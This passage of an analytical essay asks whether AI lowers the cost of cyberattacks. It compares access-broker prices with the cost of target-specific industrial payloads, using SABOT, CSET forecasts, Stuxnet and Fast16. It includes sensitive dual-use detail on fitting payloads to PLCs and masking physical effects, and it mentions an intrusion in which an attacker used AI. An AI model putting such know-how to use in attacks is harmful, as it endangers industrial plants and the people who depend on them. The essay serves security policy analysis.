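# AI assistance and the cost of cyberattacks: gaining access versus building target-specific payloads

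## The parts of a cyberattack and what each one costs

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to disrupt, alter or destroy computer systems and the information in them, or to steal that information. Attackers range from lone criminals with rented tools to the intelligence services of large states, but they all need a vulnerability, access and a payload. The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation* compares an attack to breaking into a file cabinet. The vulnerability is a lock that is easy to pick. Access is a path to the cabinet, which is much harder to reach on the International Space Station than in a Washington office. The payload is what the intruder does after picking the lock, such as destroying the papers or changing a few of them.

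Access is the ability to run commands on the target's systems. It includes both the first entry and the spread to other machines. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to make it do what the attacker wants, and is one of several ways to gain access. The payload is the part of the attack that produces the intended effect, such as theft, encryption or physical damage.

AI systems already do some of this work. According to Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly assessment of internet crime, AI tools that assemble code help the makers of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) move quickly from one product to the next. How much this help matters depends on which parts of an attack were expensive without AI.

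### From reconnaissance to payload

An attack normally begins with reconnaissance, and much of it is free. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) describes attackers searching Google, public announcements, social media profiles and Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The attacker has to collect any information missing from public sources from the target or its suppliers, and little of that information is reusable elsewhere.

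The attacker then has to get in. They might send an employee a booby-trapped document, exploit a flaw in an internet-facing server, or log in with a stolen password. They can also buy access from initial access brokers, who break into organisations and sell the way in. Brokers, ransomware crews and fraudsters all get passwords from infostealers, which are programs that harvest them from infected computers.

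The first machine an attacker gets into is rarely the one that matters, so the attacker has to spread, usually by acquiring accounts with more privileges. Attackers who buy their access sometimes get these privileges with it. *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026), a survey of five criminal forums by the security company Rapid7, found that 32.1% of the privilege levels on offer were domain administrator, an account that controls a company's whole Windows network and so leaves the buyer little spreading to do.

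Persistence means keeping access to a system after a reboot, a password change or the discovery of part of the intrusion. Assante and Lee note that capable groups set up several separate channels of control so that losing one does not end the operation. The tools for this are mostly reusable, and many ransomware platforms bundle them with tools for watching the victim and copying out data.

Payloads range from generic to custom-built. Ransomware is the standard example of a generic payload, one that works on many targets with little change. Its developers rent it to "affiliates", who carry out the attacks and share the proceeds. DragonForce, a largely Russian-speaking group, assembles its ransomware from the leaked code of two other gangs, Conti and LockBit. By contrast, a payload that must produce a chosen physical effect in one particular plant has to be made for that plant.

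### What access and ransomware sell for

Access and generic payloads have market prices, and researchers can count the offers. The access figures come from firms that monitor criminal forums. One series, from the company Darkweb IQ, appears in an annual ransomware analysis by Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, an article on the news site The Record, covers that analysis. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, gives a figure for 2025 that falls between the two ends of the Darkweb IQ series.

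| What is on sale | Period | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to one victim, average | 2023 | about $1,400 | Darkweb IQ, in The Record |
| Access to one victim, average | 2025 | about $671 | SANS Institute |
| Access to one victim, average | 2026 | $439 | Darkweb IQ, in The Record |
| Access, average asking price on three forums | second half of 2024 | $2,726 | Rapid7 |
| Access, average asking price on five forums | second half of 2025 | $113,275 | Rapid7 |
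| Access, average asking price on one of the five (RAMP) | second half of 2025 | almost $6,400 | Rapid7 |
| LockBit 5.0 ransomware | from September 2025 | a little over €400 | Europol |
| Qilin ransomware | 2025 | 15–20% of each ransom | Europol |

One average price for access fell by about two-thirds in three years, while another, from Rapid7, rose roughly fortyfold in one year. Much of Rapid7's increase comes from a change in its sample. It added two forums, and one of them, DarkForums, had by far the highest asking prices of the five. Among the forums it tracked in both years, prices rose sixfold on Exploit and halved on BreachForums. The RAMP figure is less extreme, but two sellers posted 78.8% of the threads there. All of Rapid7's figures are asking prices, which may differ from what buyers pay.

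Still, the split may reflect two real trends happening at once. Darkweb IQ attributes the falling average to an oversupply of cheap access that is hard to make much use of, while Rapid7 saw sellers move towards larger organisations and more powerful accounts. The lower figures seem the better guide to the price of an ordinary purchase. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*, drawing on Rapid7's earlier data, put 39% of sales in late 2024 between $500 and $1,000.

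Chainalysis also found that access brokers received about $14 million in 2025 and ransomware actors about $820 million, so the broker payments came to under 2% of the ransoms. Both totals are incomplete (Chainalysis expects to attribute more payments later), and some gangs break in themselves without paying a broker. Even so, the price of access does not appear to hold ransomware back.

The payload is cheap as well. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 and describes public affiliate programmes that almost anyone can join. Qilin, one of the largest, lets its affiliates keep 80–85% of each ransom. These affiliates pay mostly from the ransoms they collect and bear little of the cost of developing the software.

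### Industrial equipment and the second stage

Those markets serve attacks on information technology (IT), the computers that store and move an organisation's data. Operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment. The US standards agency NIST counts industrial control systems, building automation and transportation systems as OT.

*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) describes how a factory's control system works. Sensors measure conditions such as temperature and pressure. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, uses those readings to send commands to the pumps, heaters and motors. Human operators monitor and adjust the process on screens, and a database called the historian keeps a record. The parts often come from a few large manufacturers, but engineers put them together differently at each site. Two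 factories of the same company can make the same product by the same process and have very different control systems, because the floor plan, the local regulations or the machinery differ.

An attacker who just wants to stop a plant may not need to understand any of this, because ransomware or a wiper (malware that overwrites software) may require only network access. Generic payloads, which are not built for a specific target, can still do enormous harm. The ransomware attack on Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, according to The Record.

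An attacker needs to understand the target when they want a particular physical effect. Assante and Lee based their account of such attacks on a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, whose analysts in 2011 described an intrusion as a chain of steps that defenders can interrupt. That chain fits an attack on an office network fairly well, but for an industrial attack, Assante and Lee make it the first of two stages.

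Stage 1 is the intrusion. The attacker plans, prepares a way in, enters, sets up channels of control, and then looks around. Most of this is ordinary espionage. Much of the looking around can happen far from any machinery, because companies keep information about their industrial processes and engineering on their general corporate networks, and suppliers and contractors hold some of it too.

In Stage 2 the attacker turns that information into something that works. Assante and Lee divide it into three phases:

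- Development and tuning: the attacker builds a capability for one specific installation and one intended effect. This mostly happens on the attacker's own premises with stolen data, so the defender has almost no chance of seeing it, and it can put a long gap between the intrusion and the attack.
- Validation: the attacker tests the capability on similar or identically configured systems. For a serious effect this may mean buying the same physical equipment.
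- The attack itself: the attacker delivers the capability and runs it, sometimes with supporting actions such as showing the operators false readings.

The difficulty depends heavily on the effect the attacker wants. A simple denial of service, in which systems stop responding, is much easier than manipulating the industrial process in a planned way, and keeping the option to attack again is harder still. The attacker may also have to hide physical effects, which office intrusions mostly don't produce. *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (Green, Krotofil and Abbasi, 2017) points out that erasing log files does not hide a malfunctioning plant. Unless the damage is instantaneous, the attacker has to blind or mislead the people and systems that would respond to it, and so has to understand them too.

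The two-stage model has gaps. Attackers can skip Stage 1 when a plant has connected its control equipment directly to the internet, or when a hacked supplier already holds what they need, but skipping it doesn't help them with testing. Assante and Lee illustrate the model with cases including Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and they concede that industrial intrusions usually leave sparse forensic evidence. Green and colleagues criticize the model more sharply for treating "Attack Development and Tuning" as a single step and giving few details of how attackers get from reconnaissance to a working attack. This is the step where it would be most useful to know what AI can do.

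### What "target-specific" can mean

A payload can depend on its target in several ways, which people tend to conflate. Cary and Cebul give the example of an attacker who wants to rupture a pipeline. The attacker needs to know, among other things, which protocol the pumps use, which pumps serve the relevant section, where the equipment sits on the network, which safety features could prevent the rupture, and how much pressure would cause it.

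The protocol depends on the equipment, so code that handles it is *fitted to a device*. An attacker can reuse some of this work because many sites own the same device, but every site requires further work. Cary and Cebul mention a 2017 attack on a safety device used at 18,000 other locations. The malware would need modification before it worked at another site.

*Site intelligence* is knowledge of how one particular target is built, configured and run, such as which pumps serve which section. Attackers can't learn it from a textbook. Green and colleagues argue that they can often get the relevant project files with ordinary IT tools, since the files are stored on engineers' computers and backup servers. But no single source gives the complete picture, and attackers must then work out how the labels in the software relate to the physical equipment, which is among the most time-consuming parts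 of the job.

*Process knowledge* is knowledge of the engineering of the physical process itself, such as how much pressure the pipe can bear and what happens when it fails. Someone who has never seen this pipeline might have plenty of it. Green and colleagues coined the term "process comprehension" for an attacker's understanding of all the physical and computational features that a plant's safe operation depends on, which covers both process knowledge and site intelligence. It seems better to keep the two apart when asking about AI, because attackers have to steal site intelligence but can learn process knowledge. A language model may have absorbed a great deal of published engineering, but it will not have absorbed one plant's unpublished wiring drawings. It might well help someone who has stolen those drawings understand them.

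The means of access can be specific and the payload generic, or the reverse. The ransomware group Cl0p exploited a flaw in Oracle E-Business Suite, a package that companies use to run their finances and personnel records, before Oracle's customers could defend against it. The exploit worked only on certain versions of that product, but the payload was generic. Cl0p copied financial and personnel data and threatened its owners, which works on any company that has such data. (Rapid7 later found someone offering an exploit for the same flaw on a criminal forum, so a specific exploit can become a commodity too.) An attacker could instead enter with an ordinary stolen password and then need a payload that fits only one plant.

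### Cost and uplift

An attack takes money, time and expertise, and it carries a risk of failure. Money is the easiest of these to count. Attackers routinely accept more of one to reduce another. For example, paying a broker a few hundred dollars for access saves the time and expertise needed to break in.

That swap is much harder for a payload that fits only one target. Lin, a Stanford scholar of cyber policy, compares software with tanks in *Oft-Neglected Cost Drivers of Cyber Weapons*. A hundred copies of the same malicious program, unlike a hundred tanks, are worth no more than one, so nearly all the cost is in research and development. Because a tiny change in the target's configuration can make the program useless, its owner can spread that cost over very few targets. Lin adds the expense of intelligence support, specialist knowledge outside computing, and sometimes a whole test facility.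 He gives no dollar figures for these and expects some to be very hard to extract from government budgets. Nothing like the price table for access exists for target-specific payloads.

There is slightly more evidence on time and risk. Cary and Cebul report that attackers have stayed inside industrial targets for as long as seven months before acting. They also report that one copy of Havex, a family of espionage malware, was reportedly discovered in 2014 because it accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown. Such failures matter less to ransomware groups, which can use the same payload on the next victim. They stay in business even though only 28% of victims paid in 2025, according to Chainalysis. An attacker who wants to damage one particular plant can't move on to another target, and a failed attempt warns the defenders.

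The bottleneck is the stage whose cost or difficulty most limits the whole attack. If AI makes a different stage cheaper, the attacker saves effort but can't necessarily do anything new.

A bare claim that AI "helps hackers" is hard to evaluate. The useful quantity is uplift, which is how much more a given attacker achieves, or how much less they spend, with AI than with the other tools they have. Uplift is a difference between two conditions, so a claim about it has no clear meaning unless it specifies the attacker, the task and the baseline without AI.

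The uplift from an AI system that reliably finds a way into company networks depends on who uses it and what they could do without it. A ransomware affiliate who will attack any company that can pay could otherwise buy access from a broker, so at the 2026 average price the system saves about $439 a victim. A state agency that wants access to one particular power company may find no listing for it, in which case the system could be worth a great deal to the agency. For a novice, the system should be compared with search engines, public tools and rented malware, and the uplift could depend on whether the novice can follow the system's advice.

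In 2020, before today's language models, Cary and Cebul made a prediction that specified which attackers would benefit and how. They expected machine-learning models of an industrial process to reduce the number of failed attacks by advanced groups and to do nothing for less sophisticated ones, though this may not still hold. A baseline free of AI is also getting harder to find. Chainalysis warned that AI is already helping to industrialise the supply of access, so part of the fall to $439 may be an effect of AI.

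AI may mainly make it easier to gain access, or it may also be able to supply the code, site intelligence and process knowledge needed for a specific target. If it only makes access easier, more people will get inside industrial companies, but most of them will still have no tool more precise than ransomware. If it also shortens development and testing, more groups could become able to damage a chosen plant on purpose, and defenders might no longer be able to count on a long interval between the break-in and the attack.

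## Why target-specific payloads were expected to stay expensive

The idea that a precise, destructive payload has to be expensive is older than the debate about AI. In *Cyber-Weapons*, Rid and McBurney (2012) placed tools of attack on a spectrum "from generic but low-potential tools to specific but high-potential weaponry". They hypothesised that maximising a weapon's destructive potential significantly increases the resources, intelligence and time needed to build and deploy it, while reducing the number of targets it fits, the risk of collateral damage and its political usefulness.

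The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *On Cyberwar Hype*, reprinted much of Rid and McBurney's introduction and conclusion, including a comparison with physical weapons. They likened generic tools to paintball guns, which anyone can buy and which leave a highly visible mark but do little harm. They likened target-specific tools to modern anti-radiation missiles, which require long lead times, large research budgets and intelligence about the particular target. One of Schneier's readers concluded that a weapon can be any two of potent, broad and affordable, but not all three. Building a weapon for one target also limits its political use, because a threat works only if the other side believes that the attacker can strike, or strike again, and an attacker who has used up such a weapon may not be able to.

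The expectation that target-specific payloads would stay expensive was a hypothesis with few cases to test it on. In 2012, Stuxnet was the only prominent example of such a payload. The label "low-potential" also fits ransomware poorly, since the attack on Jaguar Land Rover caused billions of dollars of damage. The hypothesis looks stronger for attackers who want a specific physical effect than for those who would accept any kind of harm.

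Rid and McBurney also expected that malware makers might build their products in modules and sell the modules on underground markets, but they doubted that the target information and programming behind a potent weapon would be sold there as standard goods. That prediction has held up fairly well, since sellers list prices for ransomware but not for target-specific payloads. Access is a partial exception, because a broker sells entry to one particular company and the buyer can use it to collect site intelligence.

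### Few targets to share the cost

Lin's comparison with tanks makes the hypothesis a claim about unit costs. If a payload costs D to develop and works on n targets, the development cost per target is D/n. At a hypothetical D of $1 million, a ransomware developer with 1,000 victims spends $1,000 per victim on development, while the developer of a payload for a single plant spends the full $1 million on that plant.

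The same reasoning appears in work on attacks against ordinary internet users. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. Because scalable attacks reach orders of magnitude more people, a targeted attacker has to find victims worth much more than average. This is only practical if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can identify them. A related paper, *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, concludes that many technically possible attacks make no economic sense.

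Both papers concern attackers who need to make a profit. They help explain why criminals mostly avoid custom industrial payloads, but they apply less to a military or an intelligence service, which can run at a loss.

Lin notes that much of the work states put into gaining access is wasted, because commanders don't know in advance which targets they will want to attack and their forces have to prepare ways into a wide range of systems. If they intend to comply with the laws of armed conflict, they also need accurate and current information about what else an attack might damage. Cheaper access would directly reduce the expense of the wasted preparation, but it would not by itself provide that information, such as which hospital shares a power line with the target.

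### Weapons that lose their value

Lin was replying to Max Smeets's essay *How Much Does a Cyber Weapon Cost?*, which is more sympathetic to the idea that costs will fall. Smeets, then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, gave four reasons to expect this: programmers get better with practice, teams standardise and specialise, developers reuse existing malware, and lessons from one tool carry over to others. For example, the Shamoon malware, which wiped 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, contained at least four significant coding errors, and later Iranian malware seemed more carefully designed.

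Smeets's examples mostly come from the parts of an attack that were already reusable. He mentions exploit kits, a series of wipers that built on earlier ones, and the vulnerabilities and methods of spreading that related tools share. None shows that the part of a payload specific to one plant got cheaper.

He also described opposing factors that raise costs. Better defences force attackers to develop more complex tools, and governments have to compete with private employers for programmers. Above all, a cyberweapon can suddenly stop working if a software maker patches the flaw it relies on, whereas a tank wears out gradually. A state that always wants a weapon ready therefore has to keep producing new ones, and pay for people and research even when it attacks nobody.

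In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets developed this into an account of why some cyberweapons last longer than others. The factors include the type of vulnerability, access and payload, and the characteristics of the attacker and defender. He argued that short lifetimes favour great powers and might partly explain why states have used cyberweapons less than espionage tools.

A patch usually closes one way in but leaves the payload unchanged, so an attacker who finds another way in may still be able to use the same payload. The payload stops working when the plant changes, for example if engineers replace a controller or rewire a pump. AI that finds new exploits quickly would help an attacker regain access after a patch, but it would not help them adapt the payload to a changed plant.

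Other attackers can also reuse an exploit. *From exclusive to widespread*, a 2026 conference abstract by Zettl-Schabath and Roy, points out that after the public disclosure of a zero-day (a flaw that attackers could exploit before the maker had a fix), a larger set of opportunistic attackers rushes to use it on victims who have not yet patched. The original owner loses exclusive use of the exploit, and other attackers get it cheaply. A payload built for a single plant has no comparable group of later users.

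None of these writers could say what a cyberweapon costs. Smeets contrasted this with nuclear weapons, for which researchers had published a breakdown of almost 200 tasks needed to produce a first bomb. The Cornell scholar Rebecca Slayton later estimated the cost of one cyberweapon, Stuxnet. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that published cost estimates for offensive operations vary by a factor of a million.

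### SABOT and the automatic payload

The opposing argument is that software could fit the payload to the target. In *On Dynamic Malware Payloads Aimed at Programmable Logic Controllers*, McLaughlin wrote that after Stuxnet was discovered, the popular opinion was that automated attacks on controllers weren't practical without prior knowledge of the physical process. He explored malware that would instead build its payload from what it observed inside the control system, mainly to cause untargeted disruption. A year later, McLaughlin and McDaniel's *SABOT* (2012) addressed the harder case, in which an attacker wants a particular effect.

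SABOT is a proof-of-concept tool for the narrow problem of working out which device each memory address in a controller's program refers to. The program usually identifies valves, motors and sensors only by address, and in most cases the only way to match addresses to devices is to go and read the labels on the wires. An attacker could therefore understand a chemical mixing tank perfectly and still be unable to write a payload for it, because nothing in the program shows which address controls the drain valve.

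SABOT gets around this by using behaviour to match devices to addresses. The attacker describes how the plant works, with statements such as "when someone presses the start button, the valve for the first ingredient opens". SABOT converts the controller's existing program into a logical model and tries different matches between the devices in the description and the addresses in the program. For each match, a model checker (software that tests whether a statement about a system's behaviour holds) checks the attacker's statements. Once every statement holds, SABOT fills the addresses into a payload that the attacker has written using device names. In the paper's example, the altered program leaves one ingredient out of the tank.

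McLaughlin and McDaniel tried this on programs for five processes: filling containers, controlling a motor, running traffic lights, neutralising acidity and switching railway tracks. With a complete and correct description, SABOT produced correct payloads for all five. They then added features the descriptions didn't mention, such as indicator lights or a second copy of the process. For three of the five systems, the original descriptions still gave a full and correct match in every variant. For the other two, the traffic lights and the acidity system, an unexpected emergency stop button at first made the matching fail completely. After some refinements, four of the five systems matched fully and correctly in every variant. Every run took less than two minutes.

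The attacker still had to supply a great deal:

- Access to the controller, including the ability to read its program and replace it.
- Accurate knowledge of how the plant behaves.
- A goal, and enough process knowledge to know which manipulation of which devices would achieve it.

McLaughlin and McDaniel say explicitly that the tool is useless to someone who doesn't understand the plant, but they thought attackers could often get this knowledge. Railway switches and electrical substations work partly in plain view, vendors publish data sheets and sample programs, and even low-ranking insiders know how their plant behaves. An attacker who overlooked a device could still cause unintended side effects that might reveal the attack.

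The tests also favored the tool. The researchers wrote the descriptions and the programs separately, but from the same account of each process, so the simulated attacker began with very good intelligence. The processes were small and used on/off signals and timers. McLaughlin and McDaniel say that most of them had more varied devices and more complex logic than Stuxnet's target, which consisted of many identical motor drives. But they were comparing controller programs, which is little guide to how hard it is to work out how a centrifuge fails.

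Even reading the controller's program was hard to automate in general. Six years later, Keliris and Maniatakos (2018) still described automatically reverse engineering such programs as an open problem, mainly because vendors use proprietary compilers (software that turns an engineer's program into machine instructions). They proposed their own method and warned that progress would help both investigators and attackers.

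SABOT is best understood as a counterexample to one part of the argument that target-specific payloads would stay expensive. A program took seconds or minutes to match software labels to physical equipment, which had been slow work. The time needed for this step therefore depends on the available tools and is not a permanent feature of such payloads, as it had seemed to be. An attacker still needed to know the plant and the physics.

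### What CSET expected from machine learning

By 2020 the discussion had shifted from logical tools to machine learning. Cary and Cebul wrote their forecast for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) two years before ChatGPT was released, and they had in mind attackers training their own model on one plant's data.

Cary and Cebul's main evidence was an experiment on a water treatment testbed, a small research plant. Researchers trained a model of the plant using only records from its historian database. A second algorithm then used the model to find 27 ways to make a tank overflow. The attacks also worked on the real testbed, though it lacked the offline mechanical safety features that might have stopped them in a working plant.

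In a 2017 project, researchers trained a model to produce false sensor readings that would mislead a controller without setting off an alarm. The method worked on testbeds for water treatment and a gas pipeline. It was more limited where the alarm was more sensitive, and it could damage only equipment under the controller that received the false data.

Their prediction of fewer failed attacks rested on this work. Attackers would spend less time piecing together stolen information and could rehearse on their own computers. They did not expect attackers to need less reconnaissance. Attackers would still have to steal the historian's data, write code for proprietary protocols and place it correctly on the network. Attackers would also need machine learning skills. They therefore expected only states that could already attack industrial systems to benefit.

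The last step depends on the technology of the time, when somebody had to build and train a model for each target. Few attackers have the expertise to do that. A general-purpose language model is already trained, and its user can ask for help in plain English. This weakens the argument that only the most skilled attackers can benefit, but not the other arguments.

### What cheaper access can save

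These arguments are easier to compare with numbers attached. The following ones are invented, because nobody has published a reliable breakdown for real attacks.

Suppose an attack on a particular plant costs 100 units, 30 for access and 70 for the payload. If AI makes access 90% cheaper but doesn't change the cost of the payload, the total falls to 73. Even if access became free, the attacker would still pay 70, so cheaper access alone can cut the total by at most 30%.

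Now suppose that access takes 80 units and a generic payload 20. The same 90% cut brings the total down to 28.

| Invented attack | Access | Payload | Total after a 90% cut in access | Total with free access | Greatest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-specific payload | 30 | 70 | 73 | 70 | 1.43 times cheaper |
| Generic payload | 80 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 5 times cheaper |

If access makes up a share s of an attack's total cost, making access free reduces that cost by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The same arithmetic underlies Amdahl's law, which gives the maximum speedup of a program when only part of it runs faster.

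If AI instead cut the cost of the payload by 90%, the total cost of the first attack would fall to 37, about half of what it would be after a 90% cut in the cost of access.

### The cost of failed attempts

Adding up shares treats every step as certain to work, which is a weakness because attackers fail often, and a failure late in an attack can waste everything they spent earlier.

Let C_a be the cost of one try at gaining access and p_a the chance that it works. Let C_p and p_p be the same quantities for the payload. If each try at access is independent of the others, the attacker needs 1/p_a tries on average, so one successful entry costs C_a/p_a. The attacker then makes one try with the payload, at a cost of C_p. Assume that a failure loses the access too, and that the attacker has to get in again and redo the payload work. On average this takes 1/p_p full rounds, so the expected cost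 of one success is:

(1/p_p) × (C_a/p_a + C_p) = C_a/(p_a·p_p) + C_p/p_p

In an invented example, each attempt to gain access costs 10 and works 20% of the time, and each attempt with the payload costs 50 and works 25% of the time. Gaining access once costs 10/0.2 = 50 on average, so a round of gaining access and trying the payload costs 100. The attacker needs four rounds on average, which brings the average cost of a success to 400.

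| Change | Cost of one round | Average number of rounds | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 + 50 = 100 | 4 | 400 |
| p_a rises from 0.2 to 0.8 | 12.5 + 50 = 62.5 | 4 | 250 |
| p_p rises from 0.25 to 0.5 | 50 + 50 = 100 | 2 | 200 |

Doubling the payload's reliability saves more here than making access four times as reliable. It saves exactly as much as making access free, which would leave only the cost of four payload tries at 50 each. This is because p_p divides both terms, so a more reliable payload reduces both the payload work and the number of entries wasted on failed payloads.

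In effect, CSET forecast that machine learning would raise p_p for advanced attackers. SABOT would mainly lower C_p by removing some of the labour of fitting a payload to a controller. The attacker would still need to gain access in both cases, but in this example improvements to the payload are worth more than improvements to access.

### Where the model breaks down

The ranking of 200 ahead of 250 depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker redoes the payload work each time. If the attacker instead pays the 50 once and reuses the payload after each new entry, the expected cost is 250 with neither improvement, 100 with the better access and 150 with the better payload, so better access saves more. This assumption fits attacks that fail through bad luck, such as an alert operator, but not those that fail because of a mistake in the payload, which will fail again in the same way.

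It is also doubtful that attempts are independent, particularly when the attacker is targeting one plant. A failed attempt may lead the defenders to search their network and change the equipment. In the extreme case, the attacker can keep trying to get in but can use the payload only once, so the average cost over many attempts matters little. The chance of success is then p_p, which stays at 25% however cheap access becomes but rises to 50% with the better payload.

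Most attackers have more freedom than that and can change what they do when costs change. Suppose a generic payload costs 5 a try and works half the time, with access as before. At first, a success costs 110 with the generic payload and 400 with the target-specific one. When p_a rises to 0.8, these costs fall to 35 and 250. The specific attack now costs about seven times as much as the generic one, up from less than four times. An attacker who only wants money or disruption therefore has more reason to choose the generic payload. Cary and Cebul likewise thought that some groups would prefer attacks that transfer easily between industrial sites, although the variety of sites might limit such attacks to disruption.

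Cheap access also allows more attempts, which can matter more than the saving on each one. With 1,000 units to spend, an attacker can expect 2.5 successes at 400 units per success and four at 250. Getting into ten plants costs 500 units at the lower success rate and 125 at the higher one. An attacker who doesn't mind which plant they damage can explore all ten and choose the one with the weakest protection or the best documentation, which raises their p_p without any increase in skill. Criminals or terrorists who do this are carrying out their own version of the broad preparation that Lin described as a cost for states.

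The most serious problem is that the two stages aren't separate. As Assante and Lee explain in their two-stage account, attackers get much of their site intelligence by breaking in, so better access can reduce the cost of the payload and improve its chances of working. In the example, better access alone gives 250, while the better payload gives 200. Better access would match that if the extra information raised p_p from 25% to only a little over 31%.

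An effect of that size is plausible. In the water treatment experiment, one database held enough information to build a useful simulation. But stolen files are less useful to an intruder who can't interpret them. The effect of cheap access on the cost of a target-specific payload therefore depends on how much of the work is obtaining a plant's documents rather than understanding them.

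## Past attacks and what the attackers had to know

States were already sabotaging engineering work through computers in 2005, long before language models could help them. Attacks without AI give a baseline for judging what AI changes. Easier access should lead to more physical damage if the attackers mostly struggled to get in, but it may not if they got in easily and then didn't know what to do.

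Nobody has publicly reported that AI helped the attackers in the cases below. The lack of reports is close to conclusive evidence that AI wasn't used in an attack from 2005, but it is much weaker evidence for one from 2026, because an attacker can ask a chatbot about a subject such as refrigeration without leaving any trace on the victim's systems.

### Stuxnet

The United States and Israel built Stuxnet, a worm (malware that copies itself from machine to machine), to slow Iran's uranium enrichment. *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, by the journalist Kim Zetter in Zero Day, gives a timeline. In November 2005 the attackers registered the internet domains they would use to communicate with the worm. In early 2006 they tested the sabotage in the United States and showed the results to President Bush, who authorised the operation. A Dutch mole installed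 the worm in Iran in the autumn of 2007. It damaged centrifuges gradually while showing their operators normal readings, and it stayed undetected for three years, until copies spread beyond the enrichment plant at Natanz and crashed other computers.

According to Lohn, scholars lean towards the common belief that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, but they have reached no consensus. Slayton (2017) used Stuxnet to test that belief in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, measuring each side's position as the value of its operation minus the cost. According to Slayton's *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), the attackers likely spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions. Both sides seemed to value Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year.

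Slayton calls these figures order-of-magnitude estimates and says she did the analysis largely to demonstrate how uncertain any such estimate is. Her description would fit an attack costing $200 million against a defence costing $80 million, which is 2.5 times as much, but also an attack costing $900 million against a defence costing $20 million, which is 45 times as much. Her reviewer, Brandon Valeriano, objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Slayton replied that analysts study Chernobyl because it was influential, not because it was typical, and that Stuxnet achieved something many states want to do. Those are good reasons to study Stuxnet, but they don't show that its cost was typical.

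Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, identifies intelligence as the main expense. Skilled labour made up most of the cost for both attackers and defenders, and the attackers needed nuclear engineers as well as hackers. Engineers pass on much of the knowledge needed to run an industrial control system without writing it down, so the attackers needed human spies to collect it.

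Green and colleagues, by contrast, stressed how much an intruder can learn from project files on engineers' computers. The two claims are compatible, because a file can show how engineers programmed a controller but leave out the settings and habits that keep fragile centrifuges running. AI that interprets stolen files would help an attacker understand the programming but would not help much with those missing settings and habits.

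Stuxnet doesn't clearly show that the payload was the bottleneck, though. Slayton doesn't divide her total between access and payload. Access was also hard, because the target was cut off from the internet and the attackers needed a human agent to reach it.

Slayton estimates that the attack set Iran's programme back by less than three months, a modest result for the money. But if a delay is worth its share of the programme's annual value, three months would be worth $2.5 billion, well above the likely cost of the attack. This rough estimate supports her view that neither side was fixated on costs. Saving tens of millions of dollars would probably not have changed the decision to attack, but a faster or more reliable payload might have mattered a great deal.

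In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay used the same attack to argue against what he called the Cyber Revolution thesis. According to this thesis, the internet gives weaker states an advantage over stronger ones, attacking is getting easier, and anonymity undermines deterrence. Lindsay concluded that cyber capabilities can marginally increase the power of strong states over weak ones, because turning code into a weapon is complex. He also concluded that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is intact. His evidence is mainly one attack by two states with very capable intelligence services, so it doesn't show what a weaker attacker could do against an easier target.

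### Fast16 and the knowledge in its triggers

A second case of precise sabotage from the same period became public only in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet* reports that the security company SentinelOne found Fast16, malware from 2005. It made engineering software on ordinary Windows computers give wrong results when simulating physical processes, without touching any machinery.

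Symantec's *Fast16* identifies two of the programs that the fast16 malware tampered with, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. Engineers use such software to study car crashes as well as explosions, but fast16 acted only on simulations of high explosives compressing a very dense material, and only once the density reached a level that uranium reaches inside an implosion bomb. Its developers therefore had to know how a nuclear weapon works, which mathematical models weapon designers would use, and which numbers to falsify. Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, written by nuclear analysts, says the likely victims were specialists who calculated implosions for a weapons programme.

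Besides this process knowledge, the developers had site intelligence. Fast16 contained separate code for up to ten builds of the simulation software. According to Zero Day, the developers hadn't added the builds in release order, which suggests that they were following what the target's engineers had installed. In at least one case they added an older version after a newer one. The engineers may have gone back to the older version because they blamed the software for their strange results.

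Spreading fast16 required much less knowledge. SentinelOne found that it copied itself through shared folders with default or weak administrator passwords. Some of the supporting code was more sophisticated, including a component that altered programs as they loaded, which SentinelOne rated above the commodity tools of its time. Nobody has explained how fast16 first got into its target's network, so the effort required for that step is unknown.

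The effect of fast16 is also unknown. David Albright, a physicist who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that small changes would probably not have looked unusual to the engineers, who would have wasted time trying to fix a design that wasn't failing. Symantec was less sure that the changes would go unnoticed, because altering single values could create inconsistencies that an expert would spot. Albright thinks Iran was the target but could not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. Zetter cites evidence that the United States, Israel or another ally was behind fast16. If so, it would be a second case that fits Lindsay's conclusion.

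### Three cases from 2026

Weaker attackers have since caused some physical damage of their own. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* summarises about forty incidents that the security company Kaspersky collected for the second quarter of 2026. Most involved phishing, backdoors or ransomware, and only a handful reached machinery. (One of the forty, an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey in which the attacker used AI, doesn't belong in the baseline.)

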